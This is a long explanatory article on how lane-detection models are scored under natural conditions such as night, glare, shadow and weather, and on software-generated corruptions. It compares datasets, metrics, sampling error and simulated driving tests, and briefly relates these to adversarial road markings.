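# Lane Detection Under Natural Corruptions and Environmental Illusions: The Benchmarks and Their Relation to Adversarial Robustness

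## Lane detectors, their scores and the disturbances they face

Lane detection is the computer-vision task of finding the lines that bound traffic lanes in images from a car's forward camera. It is the first step in lane keeping, lane centering and lane changing, and makers of high-definition road maps also run lane detection models offline. Early programs searched for edges and characteristic colors. Deep neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled images, replaced those programs after 2017, when the top three teams in a contest held by the self-driving-truck company TuSimple all used such networks.

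The best lane detectors now make few mistakes on a dry highway with fresh paint. In other conditions, the paint may be worn, covered by cars or washed out by a low sun, and nearby tar seams and shadows can look much like it. Some researchers measure how much detectors are affected by such natural conditions, meaning anything that unintentionally makes lanes harder to see or read. Others, working in computer security, design patches and lines for the road that make a detector fail. If success against natural conditions carried over to deliberate deception, one testing program could serve both purposes. Otherwise, a detector that works very well at night and in rain might still direct a car off the road because of a stain designed to fool it.

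### From image to steering

A lane detector returns, for each line it finds, a list of positions in the image. LaneATT, the detector that Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) presented in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*, uses 72 equally spaced heights, the same for every image, so a line reduces to one horizontal position per height plus a note of where it starts and ends. (Papers in this field often write "lane" for the line itself.)

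A lane-centering system turns those positions into steering. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, connected several detectors to the steering code of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their program sets the desired path midway between the car's own left and right lines, and the controller plans the steering needed to reach it. An error in one line therefore moves the path by half as much. Sato and Chen estimate that a car in the middle of a 3.6-meter highway lane touches the line after drifting 0.735 meters, so misplacing one line by about 1.5 meters is enough to cause this if the controller follows the path exactly. If the detector mistakes the next lane's left line for the car's own, the path moves even farther, by half a lane.

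### Five families of detector

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts lane detectors into five families by how they represent a lane line.

Segmentation models label every pixel as line or background. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents SCNN, a network that treats the four lines nearest the car as separate classes. SCNN passes information across the image row by row and column by column, so that visible dashes help fill in a hidden stretch. A separate step then picks the strongest response for each line every 20 rows and joins these points with a smooth curve.

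Keypoint models detect individual points on lane lines and then group them by line. Older ones linked each point to its neighbor, so one wrong link could spoil the rest of the line. GANet, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection*, instead predicts each point's offset from the start of its line and groups the points that have the same predicted start.

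Anchor-based models start with straight candidate lines at fixed positions and slopes. For each candidate, LaneATT predicts how likely a real line is to lie there and how far sideways each point must move to meet it. The standard version uses 1,000 candidates and removes near-duplicates at the end.

Row-wise classification models divide a fixed set of image rows into cells and choose, for each line and each row, the cell that contains the line, or none. Qin, Wang and Li (2020) presented one such model, UFLD, in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection*. UFLD needs about 17,000 calculations for this final choice, compared with their figure of 1.15 million for pixel-by-pixel labelling. Its light version processes more than 300 images a second.

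Curve-fitting models predict the parameters of a whole curve. BezierLaneNet, by Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling*, predicts the four control points of a cubic Bézier curve, which lie in the image near the line they describe. Earlier curve-fitting models predicted polynomial coefficients, which are harder for networks to learn.

Qin and colleagues argue that a detector that uses the whole image can locate a line hidden behind a truck from the other lines, the shape of the road and even the direction of the cars. Feng and colleagues hold that segmentation suffers under occlusion and extreme lighting because it works locally, and that whole curves are naturally robust to adverse conditions. Both groups are arguing for their own designs, and a model that readily completes a line from little evidence may also complete one that is not there.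 Strong learned assumptions can cause errors on real lines too. Tabelini and colleagues describe PolyLaneNet, an earlier polynomial model, as heavily biased toward straight lines, since sharp bends are rare in the training data.

### Two rules for a correct line

Almost every result on robustness takes the form of a score that falls, and two scoring rules dominate. TuSimple published its rule with a set of 6,408 highway images taken in steady light. Human labels give the position of each line at fixed heights, ten pixels apart, in an image 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled point, and

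accuracy = correct points ÷ labelled points, summed over all test images.

TuSimple also judges whole lines. A predicted line is a true positive once 85% of its points are correct; otherwise it is a false positive, and a labelled line that no prediction matches is a false negative. From these counts follow

precision = true positives ÷ all predicted lines,

recall = true positives ÷ all labelled lines,

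F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

False lines don't affect accuracy, because a line reported where none exists changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. When Tabelini and colleagues ran the published code of the smaller UFLD on TuSimple, they got an accuracy of 95.8% but an F1 of 87.9%, and 19% of the lines the model reported were false. False lines are the error of most interest when a disturbance looks like a lane line, and a study that reports only accuracy can miss them.

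Pan and colleagues' dataset, CULane, holds 133,235 frames from drives in and around Beijing, with test images labelled by condition, such as night or shadow. They scored predictions by area rather than by single points. The scoring program draws each predicted and each labelled line as a band 30 pixels wide and computes the intersection over union (IoU), the area two bands share divided by the total area they cover. A prediction with an IoU above 0.5 is a true positive. Pan and colleagues also gave results at a looser threshold of 0.3, but 0.5 became the standard. F1 follows from the same formula as above.

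An example shows how the rules differ. Suppose an image contains two vertical labelled lines, each with 40 points. The detector places the left line 15 pixels too far to the right along its whole length. It traces the right line perfectly for the nearest 30 points but is 40 pixels off at the farthest 10.

Under TuSimple's rule, all 40 points on the left line are correct, so it passes. Only 30 of the 40 points on the right line are correct (75%), so it fails. Accuracy is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Under CULane's rule, the left line fails because two upright bands 30 pixels wide and offset by 15 pixels share only a third of their combined area, an IoU of about 0.33. The right line passes because its bands coincide over three quarters of their length, which gives an IoU of about 0.6. The two rules pass different lines, but each gives one true positive, one false positive and one false negative,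 for an F1 of 50%.

Two upright bands, each 30 pixels wide and set d pixels apart, have an IoU of (30 − d) ÷ (30 + d), which falls to the 0.5 threshold when d reaches 10. For an upright line, CULane therefore tolerates half the sideways error that TuSimple does, even though its images are wider. It tolerates more for slanted lines, because the band's width is measured at right angles to the line. A disturbance that shifts every detected line sideways by 12 or 15 pixels could leave a TuSimple score unchanged but drastically lower a CULane score.

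TuSimple accuracy is lenient in another way. As Sato and Chen apply it, a detector also gets credit for marking no line at heights where there is none, such as rows of sky. If the image in the example had 16 such rows above the lines, accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 91%. A detector that misses a line altogether still gets this credit, so the score understates the damage. Feng and colleagues found the official TuSimple metrics too loose to distinguish one type of curve from another and used a finer measure. Tabelini and colleagues consider results on the dataset saturated.

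Sato and Chen also object that nobody has justified the 20-pixel and 85% limits by what a car needs. Detected lines that run parallel to the real ones can keep a car in its lane even if every point is more than 20 pixels off, and an error close to the car matters more than the same error near the horizon. The scores also weight all lines equally, although only the two beside the car determine its path. The evidence conflicts on which lines are harder to detect. Sato and Chen scored only the two lines beside the car on 30 TuSimple clips and got 87% accuracy for UFLD, against a published 95.87% for all lines. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (2022), which presents UFLD's successor, reports that row-wise detection locates side lines much less accurately than the car's own. Thirty clips is a small sample, but in either case an average over all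 lines can hide a failure on those two.

### Corruptions, illusions and adversarial markings

Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to very different kinds of disturbance. The disturbances differ in whether they cover all or part of the image, whether they hide a lane line or imitate one, and whether someone optimized them against a model.

| | Extent | Effect on lane lines | Optimized against a model |
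|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruption | Whole image | Hides them, by degrading everything | No |
| Environmental illusion | Part of the image | Hides them, imitates them, or both | No |
| Adversarial marking | Part of the image | Imitates a line, or misleads the model without resembling one | Yes |

Common corruptions are noise, blur, fog, snow and similar effects, which researchers usually add to finished images with software at graded strengths. Real fog and darkness also cover the whole image and hide lines, but the camera records them directly, and their effects may differ from those of the software versions. "Environmental illusion" is Zhang and colleagues' term for natural features confined to part of a scene, such as shadows, reflections, tire marks and road repairs. They also include traffic that blocks the view, although it doesn't imitate anything. An adversarial marking is a patch,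 line or stain on the road whose pattern or placement someone has optimized to make a detector fail. The best-known example, the Dirty Road Patch, looks like a dirty piece of road surface. Such an attack is white-box if the optimization uses the model's internals and black-box if it uses only the outputs.

A fence shadow can hide lane paint by darkening it, and it can also imitate paint. Zhang and colleagues observe that light falling between the bars of a railing throws bright strips on the asphalt that closely resemble lane lines. A natural shadow of this kind is an environmental illusion because nobody designed it to fool a model. In a simulator, however, a researcher sets the angle of the light. Trying many angles and keeping the one that most confuses a particular detector would make the shadow an adversarial marking, even though it would look no different. Zhang and colleagues used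 a milder form of selection. To decide which illusions to simulate, they combined crash records and the frequency of each feature in driving data with the failure rates in OpenPilot logs. This is far from optimizing an image against a model, but it favors features that had already caused trouble.

The sealed crack, a thin strip of tar laid along the road to keep water out, also belongs with the illusions, because it is local and can imitate a line. A Dirty Road Patch is deliberately made to look like a road repair, and a driver could not reliably tell from a photograph which of the two was optimized to fool a detector. They differ in how the marking came about, and so in what a failure proves. A crack that fools a detector is a sample from the roads as they are. An optimized patch comes from a search for something close to the worst case within the limits that the attacker accepted, such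 as a grayscale pattern of a certain size.

A fake white lane line painted by a prankster fits none of the rows in the table. It is local and imitates a lane line, but it is not a natural condition because somebody meant it to deceive, and it is not an adversarial marking because nobody tuned it to a model. It becomes adversarial if the prankster tries several positions and keeps the one that turns the car. Sato and Chen automated that search over the start, end and width of a drawn line. Unoptimized fake lines are useful to researchers because comparing one with an optimized line of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from an extra line on the road and how much from the search.

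### Drops, and the correlation in question

Researchers measure the harm a disturbance does by comparing a detector's score with and without it. The comparison is most reliable when each disturbed image is paired with a clean image of the same scene, so that only the disturbance differs. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the disturbed score, in points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean score.

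Choosing between absolute and relative drops can reverse a robustness ranking. In the simulated scenes of Zhang and colleagues, illusions cut GANet's average F1 from 83.25 to 68.64 and UFLD's from 31.65 to 23.57. GANet lost more points (14.6 against 8.1), but UFLD lost a larger share of its clean score (26% against 18%). In accuracy, GANet has both the larger absolute drop and the larger relative drop. A detector with a low clean score has few points to lose, so its absolute drop can look small, while its relative drop is sensitive to small changes in score. Claiming that one model is more robust than another therefore requires stating the score used, the type of drop and the clean baseline.

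The central question is whether detectors whose scores drop little under natural conditions also tend to drop little under adversarial markings. Both absolute drops are measured from the same clean score, so strong detectors have more points to lose in each case, and this alone may produce a correlation. With four detectors, two unrelated rankings would also agree perfectly one time in 24. A correlation across existing models would still not show whether training a detector to withstand shadows also makes it withstand patches, which only an experiment that changes the training can settle.

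## Filmed driving data sorted by condition

The simplest way to test lane detectors in natural conditions is to film ordinary drives and sort the images by what makes them difficult. CULane established this approach in 2017, and papers on new detectors still report a score for each of its hard subsets.

### CULane's images, labels and categories

Pan and colleagues put cameras on six cars with different drivers and recorded more than 55 hours of video on city streets, country roads and highways in Beijing. They extracted 133,235 frames, about one every 1.5 seconds. Of these, 88,880 are for training, 9,675 for validation (checks during development) and 34,680 for testing. The released dataset's folders are labeled with driver numbers, and the three folders of test frames have different numbers from the three that hold the rest. Detectors are therefore tested on new recordings, though from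 the same city.

Annotators traced each lane line as a smooth curve. Where a car covered a line or the paint had worn away, they inferred its position from the surroundings, because Pan and colleagues wanted detectors to do the same. They marked at most four lines per image and left out lines on the far side of a barrier, so detecting a real line can count as an error. *HG-Lane* (2026), which uses CULane to generate bad-weather scenes, shows an example where the detector ADNet finds the leftmost line on the road but the labels omit it.

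Only the test images have condition labels. Pan and colleagues divided them into Normal and eight harder categories, which together make up 72.3% of the test set. No line images have no visible paint, Dazzle light images have glare, and Arrow images have arrows painted on the road. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) lists the share of every category except Dazzle light, which must account for the remaining 1.4%. Multiplying a category's share by 34,680, the size of the test set, gives its approximate number of images.

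| Category | Share of test images | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 9,600 |
| Crowded | 23.4% | 8,100 |
| Night | 20.3% | 7,000 |
| No line | 11.7% | 4,100 |
| Crossroad | 9.0% | 3,100 |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 940 |
| Arrow | 2.6% | 900 |
| Dazzle light | 1.4% | 490 |
| Curve | 1.2% | 420 |

Crossroad images contain no lanes, as Tabelini and colleagues explain, so there are no true positives and F1 is zero whether a detector reports one false line or a thousand. Researchers count the false lines instead. SCNN reported 1,990, or about 64 per 100 images. Crossroad is the only part of CULane that isolates the error of reporting a line where none exists.

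### Scores by condition, 2017 to 2026

The next table compares SCNN, which Pan and colleagues published with the dataset, with three detectors from 2026. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* adds a module called CDO to several existing models, including the segmentation model ERFNet. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection*, modify the anchor-based ADNet so that it follows long, partly hidden lines better and prefers candidates close to a real line. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, present an anchor-based model that estimates both whether a line exists and how well each candidate fits. GFSR has the highest total in their comparison. A dash means the paper gives no score for that category.

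| F1 at IoU 0.5 | SCNN (2017) | ERFNet with CDO (2026) | Modified ADNet (2026) | GFSR (2026) | Change, SCNN to GFSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 94.3 | +3.7 |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 87.9 | – | 90.5 | +6.4 |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 74.8 | – | 83.5 | +16.6 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 80.2 | +10.5 |
| Curve | 64.4 | 68.6 | – | 77.7 | +13.3 |
| Night | 66.1 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | +10.5 |
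| Dazzle light | 58.5 | – | – | 76.0 | +17.5 |
| No line | 43.4 | 47.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | +12.0 |
| Whole test set | 71.6 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.5 | +9.9 |
| Crossroad (false lines) | 1,990 | 2,472 | 1,499 | 880 | −1,110 |

Scores under glare and shadow have risen most. The gap to a perfect score on Shadow has halved, from 33 points to 16.5. The Night score has risen about as much as the score for the whole test set, but it is still 18 points below Normal. The No line category has by far the lowest scores. Its top score has risen 12 points in nine years and is still only slightly more than half the maximum.

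Some of the early progress on shadows came from SCNN's passing of information across rows and columns. Pan and colleagues tested the same network with and without this step. Adding it raised F1 by 12.2 points on Shadow but only 3.4 on Curve, which fits the idea that visible stretches of a line help the network fill in a darkened one. They also tried DenseCRF, a standard method for cleaning up pixel labels. It raised F1 on Shadow from 54.7 to 56.3 but lowered it in every other category and added false lines at crossroads.

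Detectors designed for a particular condition do not always score best on it. LaneATT, which Tabelini and colleagues presented in 2020, outscored all the other detectors they compared on Night and Shadow, including SIM-CycleGAN, which was designed for those two conditions.

A detector's total score can rise while it gets worse at something important. Adding CDO to ERFNet raised the total from 73.5 to 74.9, but false lines at crossroads rose from 2,103 to 2,472, more than the count reported for SCNN in 2017. In ENet, a smaller model, the same module raised the total by 1.8 points but lowered the Shadow score by almost one point. Because Shadow makes up 2.7% of the images, a ten-point change there would move the total by only about 0.3 points.

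These category scores also don't show how precisely a detector places lines. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, an upright line can be ten pixels off and still count as correct, compared with about four pixels at 0.75. GFSR's F1 for the whole test set falls from 81.5 to 65.0 at the stricter threshold. Wang and colleagues analyze sharp bends at several thresholds, but the Night score in the table above uses 0.5, so a detector that still finds lines at night but places them less accurately could score almost as well in that column.

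### What the categories leave mixed together

The 18-point gap between GFSR's Normal and Night scores does not isolate the effect of darkness, because CULane does not pair its night images with clean daytime images of the same street and traffic. The night images may also show busier roads, other districts or more bends. Suppose a detector scored 94 on open roads and 80 in heavy traffic, whatever the hour. If 60% of the night images showed heavy traffic and none of the Normal images did, the detector would score about 86 at night. Traffic alone would then account for eight of the 18 points.

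This problem appears in practice in results on VIL-100, another set of filmed drives. Cai and colleagues split its 2,000 test images by how much of the lane lines is hidden. The unmodified ADNet scored 92.6 on images without occlusion and, as expected, less on those with partial occlusion (85.4). But it scored 93.5 on images with full occlusion, higher than in any other group. Hiding a line cannot make it easier to find, so something else must have made those images easy. Part of the reason may be that they have fewer labelled lines, 4.0 on average against 4.5 for partial occlusion. ADNet does slightly worse on scenes with five lines than on scenes with four (88.9 against 90.2), but that difference is much too small to explain the whole reversal.

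Comparing detectors on the same subset avoids this problem because every detector is tested on the same images. CULane can show that GFSR finds more lane lines than SCNN on Beijing roads at night, but not how much night conditions reduce either detector's performance. That reduction must be measured to assess robustness in the sense of a small drop.

Each image has only one label, even when conditions combine. A crowded street at night must be labelled either Crowded or Night, and Pan and colleagues give no rule for choosing. Darkness with heavy traffic, or glare on a bend, may well be harder than either condition alone, but such combinations are not scored separately. The labels also do not record severity. A brightly lit avenue and an unlit country road would both count as Night, so the data cannot be used to tell whether a detector fails gradually or suddenly as the light fades.

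The Shadow category has a further weakness as evidence on environmental illusions. A low F1 can result from missing paint in the shade or from mistaking a shadow's edge for paint, and the published tables report false lines separately only for Crossroad. A building's wide shadow and a fence's thin stripes of shadow would also share the label, though only the stripes look much like lane lines.

The labels are partly guesswork. On No line images, F1 measures agreement with an annotator's opinion of where the lines should be, and Pan and colleagues don't say how closely two annotators would agree. GFSR falls 45 points short of a perfect F1 on these images, and some of that gap may reflect uncertainty about where the lines belong.

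Labels can also be faulty. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, a survey of 78 traffic-scene datasets, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) name inconsistent or insufficient annotations as a recurring limitation. Even a small misplacement would matter under CULane's scoring rule. If the label for an upright line is ten pixels out of place, a perfect prediction only just passes, and one slightly farther from the label fails.

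### Sampling error in the small subsets

Dazzle light, with about 490 images, is the smallest subset defined by lighting. (Curve is smaller still.) A rough estimate of its sampling error treats F1 as a proportion *p* of *n* independent lines, which is reasonable when a detector reports about as many lines as the labels contain. The standard error is then

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Assuming three labelled lines per image, the sample has about 1,470 lines. At an F1 of 76%, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.2 points.

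This interval is too narrow because lines in the same image tend to be detected or missed together. Treating each image as a single observation widens it to 3.8 points either way. Neighboring frames also resemble each other. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CULane's training images before training GFSR, leaving 55,698 of 88,880, but kept all the test images. If the glare images include near-duplicates at the same rate, the interval widens to 4.8 points either way.

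The table compares the first two estimates with the gap between the highest and lowest scores of three leading detectors: GFSR, its predecessor CLRerNet, and DLNet. The scores all come from Wang and colleagues, and the detectors share the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features.

| Subset | 95% interval, lines independent | 95% interval, images independent | Spread of the three detectors |
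|---|---|---|---|
| Dazzle light | ±2.2 | ±3.8 | 1.8 |
| Shadow | ±1.4 | ±2.4 | 0.4 |
| Night | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | 0.4 |

In all three subsets, the leaders differ by less than the sampling error of a single score. DLNet leads GFSR on Dazzle light by 0.25 points, or about four lines.

The intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between detectors. All the detectors are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers every score, and the error in the difference between two scores depends only on the lines that one detector finds and the other misses. If two detectors disagreed on 10% of the 1,470 glare lines, and the lines were independent, the interval around their difference would be about 1.6 points either way. DLNet's lead over GFSR would still be far too small to distinguish from chance, and its 1.8-point lead over CLRerNet would be borderline. Wang and colleagues do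 not publish how often the detectors disagree, so readers cannot do this calculation with the real figures.

Scores on the small subsets also vary with the backbone. Across six versions of GFSR, the Night score stays between 75.9 and 76.6, while the Dazzle light score ranges from 72.0 to 76.0. Some of that range may reflect a real effect of the backbone, since ResNet-101, the deepest in the comparison, gives the lowest Dazzle light score of any version of CLRNet and of CLRerNet, and the second lowest of any version of GFSR. But the four-point range between versions of GFSR is more than twice the spread between the three leaders.

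Wang and colleagues list CLRerNet with a ResNet-34 backbone at 76.53 on Night. Cai and colleagues list the same model at 76.02, though every other score that appears in both tables is identical. The 76.53 is probably a copying error, since it also appears in the row for CLRerNet with another backbone. The half-point difference is larger than the whole spread among the leading models on Night.

The hard subsets still show nearly a decade of progress. The gain of 17.5 points on Dazzle light since SCNN is several times as large as any of these intervals. But the subsets, except perhaps the largest, are too small to show which of this year's detectors is best.

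### Night, rain and shadow in other filmed datasets

CULane has no category for rain. In *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a review of 20 datasets, Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann (2025) list only day, night and clear weather for CULane, and consider its conditions, surroundings and lanes too limited for lane detection today. Three other filmed datasets with condition labels fill part of the gap.

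| | Images with lane labels | Night | Rain and other weather | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CULane | 133,235 | Own test subset | None | Own test subset |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | Yes | Rain, fog, snowfall | No |
| VIL-100 | 10,000 | Yes | Fog | In part |
| OpenLane | 197,788 | Own test subset | Rain and fog, under "Extreme Weather" | No |

BDD100K, filmed in the United States, has the widest range of weather. It also has attributes describing the whole scene, which researchers can use to train image classifiers, according to Huang and colleagues. In principle, a researcher could also use them to select images that are both dark and wet, which CULane's single label does not allow. So far, researchers have made little use of BDD100K's weather to compare the newest detectors. Wang and colleagues tested GFSR on CULane and CurveLanes, a dataset of curved roads, while Cai and colleagues used VIL-100,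 CULane and TuSimple.

VIL-100 has 100 clips of 100 frames each, in ten scene classes, including crowded roads, bends, fog and night. It adds fog and video, but it is small. Its 2,000 test frames come from 20 clips, an average of two per class. Frames from one clip show the same road in the same light, so a score for fog could be based on only two drives. The small number of clips may also explain the odd result for full occlusion, if a few easy clips supplied most of those images.

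OpenLane contributes the most on night and weather together. It uses 1,000 segments of Waymo's recordings from Phoenix and San Francisco and labels every lane line in view, up to 24 in one frame. It reports separate test scores for night, extreme weather, curves, slopes, intersections, and places where lanes merge or split. *PoseDriver* (2026), which finds lanes as chains of keypoints, reports an F1 of 63.6 overall, 61.0 at night and 58.3 in extreme weather. CondLSTR-L, the previous leader, scores only 0.2 points lower overall but 3.7 lower at night and 3.2 lower in extreme weather, differences that the overall score doesn't show.

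The night scores on OpenLane and CULane are not comparable. Although *PoseDriver* uses the looser IoU threshold of 0.3, its scores are much lower than GFSR's on CULane, where a detector has to find at most four lines. The "Extreme Weather" category combines rain and fog, although water on the road reflects light and fog reduces contrast.

A few filmed datasets come closer to having severity levels for rain. VPGNet, filmed in Seoul, distinguishes rain from heavy rain, and about 23% of its 21,097 frames show wet conditions, but Gamerdinger and colleagues list it among the datasets that are no longer available. ONCE-3DLanes, which is public, includes several intensities of rain. Neither dataset includes footage of the same road in dry conditions.

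Gamerdinger and colleagues also rank the datasets by a quality score between 0 and 1. OpenLane comes first with 0.73, BDD100K third with 0.59, CULane eighth with 0.49 and VIL-100 thirteenth with 0.39. The part of the score that covers conditions counts how many of seven occur at all: day, night, clear weather, rain, fog, snowfall and snow on the road. One foggy clip earns as much credit as thousands, and glare, shadow and missing paint earn none. The ranking is therefore some guide to weather and none to the local features that can pass for lane lines. (The reviewers also have a dataset of their own in the ranking, the simulated SnowyLane, in fifth place.)

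Zhang and colleagues compare eight filmed datasets with their own simulated ones, LanEvil and LanEvil++, on those local features. OpenLane is not among the eight.

| | Traffic obstruction | Road damage | Shadow | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CULane | Partial | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| BDD100K | Included | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| VIL-100 | Included | Partial | Partial | Partial |
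| LanEvil and LanEvil++ | Included | Included | Included | Included |

Zhang and colleagues rate rival datasets on the four categories around which they built their own. Their table gives marks but no image counts, and some of the marks are hard to take literally. BDD100K is marked "missing" for both shadow and reflection, which is unlikely to be true of 100,000 road images. CurveLanes gets the same marks, although Gamerdinger and colleagues mention shaded areas and wet roads among its scenes. CULane gets only "partial" for shadow, although about 940 of its test images have that label.

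The marks are better read as a record of what someone has labelled than of what the cameras saw. Cracks, tar seams, tire marks and reflections must appear in many of these images, but with the possible exception of VIL-100, nobody has labelled where they are. A narrower criticism therefore seems fair, which is that researchers cannot use the existing labels to count how often a detector mistakes one of these features for a lane line.

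## Computer-generated corruptions and simulated weather

With software, researchers can pair each corrupted image with a clean version, which the filmed subsets don't include. They score a model on clean images, add fog or blur to them, and score it again against the same labels. Most such studies test object detectors or models that steer a car, so their results apply only indirectly to lane detectors.

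### Fifteen corruptions at five severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the method for programs that name the object in a photograph. Their test set, ImageNet-C, consists of altered copies of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It covers 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so every image has 75 altered copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data.

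Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For each corruption,

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels.

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the increase in error caused by corruption. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative version did not improve. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images because it made fewer errors in general.

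Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection, including street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Their summary scores need no reference model. If *P*(*c*, *s*) is the score under corruption *c* at severity level *s*, then

mean performance under corruption (mPC) = sum of all *P*(*c*, *s*) ÷ (15 × 5),

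relative performance under corruption (rPC) = mPC ÷ clean score.

The relative drop is 1 − rPC. Suppose a lane detector has a clean F1 of 80 and a researcher tests it on only two corruptions.

| F1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 78 | 74 | 68 | 58 | 42 | 64 |
| Motion blur | 79 | 78 | 76 | 72 | 65 | 74 |

The mPC is (64 + 74) ÷ 2 = 69, and the rPC is 69 ÷ 80, or about 86%. The scores at each level show that this detector loses little in thin fog but fails quickly as the fog thickens, while its score under blur declines slowly.

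On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, scored 36.4 on clean images but had an mPC of only 12.2, about a third as high. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, a larger backbone raised the clean score from 36.3 to 41.3 and the mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. The gap between the two scores stayed at about 18 points, while the rPC rose from 50% to 57%.

Michaelis and colleagues also examined whether software corruptions predict performance in real weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images together with copies repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes the model rely less on texture. On Cityscapes, this raised the mPC from 12.2 to 17.2 with almost no loss in the clean score. The same kind of training helped much less on real images from BDD100K, where the score rose from 21.5 to 22.5 at night and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow. Training on the repainted copies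 alone raised the rPC on Cityscapes from 33% to 52%, but lowered the share of the daytime score that the model kept at night from 72% to 70%. Better performance on software corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform better at night.

### Why lane images need their own tests

Results for the 15 corruptions on CULane or TuSimple images are hard to find. *LanEvil* (2024) says that benchmarks of natural corruptions for lane detection are rare and that earlier work on driving focused on more general perception tasks. Related work includes the generated scenes of *HG-Lane*. Zhang and colleagues also tested their defense, developed with LanEvil++, on ordinary corruptions.

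The software that Michaelis and colleagues released accepts images of any size, so a full test on CULane would take little effort. The test would need some changes, however, because elastic stretching moves the lane lines but not their labels. A detector that correctly followed a displaced line could then be marked wrong.

Fog is a problem too. The ImageNet-C version lays a random cloud texture over a photograph without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which takes distance into account. In the usual physical model, the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance *d* is

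e^(−β*d*),

where β measures the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per meter, the strongest level in their test, 82% of the light arrives from a lane marking 10 meters away but only 37% from one 50 meters away. A lane detector could still see the near end of each line and extend it. Under a uniform fog filter it might lose both ends, and its score would then exaggerate the danger.

### Image filters in simulated driving

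The most extensive driving tests use models that do not predict lane lines. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested two such models in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. SegFormer labels every pixel with a class such as road or vehicle. DAVE-2 turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands, so it has no predicted lines to compare with labels.

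Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 image perturbations (changes that software makes to an image) from earlier papers and kept 32. Besides most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, the list includes false colors, shifted and rescaled images, black rectangles, and dotted or zigzag lines across the picture. For SegFormer they left out shifting and rescaling, because the pixel labels would no longer have matched. They set the strengths by eye, increasing each effect until they could no longer understand the scene. They made the last intelligible version level 5 and divided the range below it into equal steps.

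DAVE-2 was trained separately in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and then run in closed-loop tests, in which the model's output steers the car and so changes the next image. Each perturbation was applied on ten roads at five levels, making 50 drives per simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or did not finish within 200 seconds. Without perturbations, the model completed all ten roads in both simulators. The table shows some of the results and gives SegFormer's score as an average IoU.

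| Perturbation | SegFormer, IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, drives completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted image | – | 20% | 64% |
| False color | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Dotted lines | 0.66 | 92% | 80% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

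Shifted images, false color and snow did the most harm in Udacity. Phase scrambling (which disorders the frequencies that make up the image), rescaling and increased saturation were the worst in Donkey Car, all at 46%. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulators' different vehicle physics probably explains why the Udacity car failed more often. But each version of DAVE-2 was also trained on different scenery, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

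The two kinds of model also have different weaknesses. Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but nearly harmless to DAVE-2. Snow barely affected SegFormer but stopped DAVE-2 in 70% of the Udacity drives. The perturbations that most harm either model would therefore be a poor guide to which ones most harm a lane detector.

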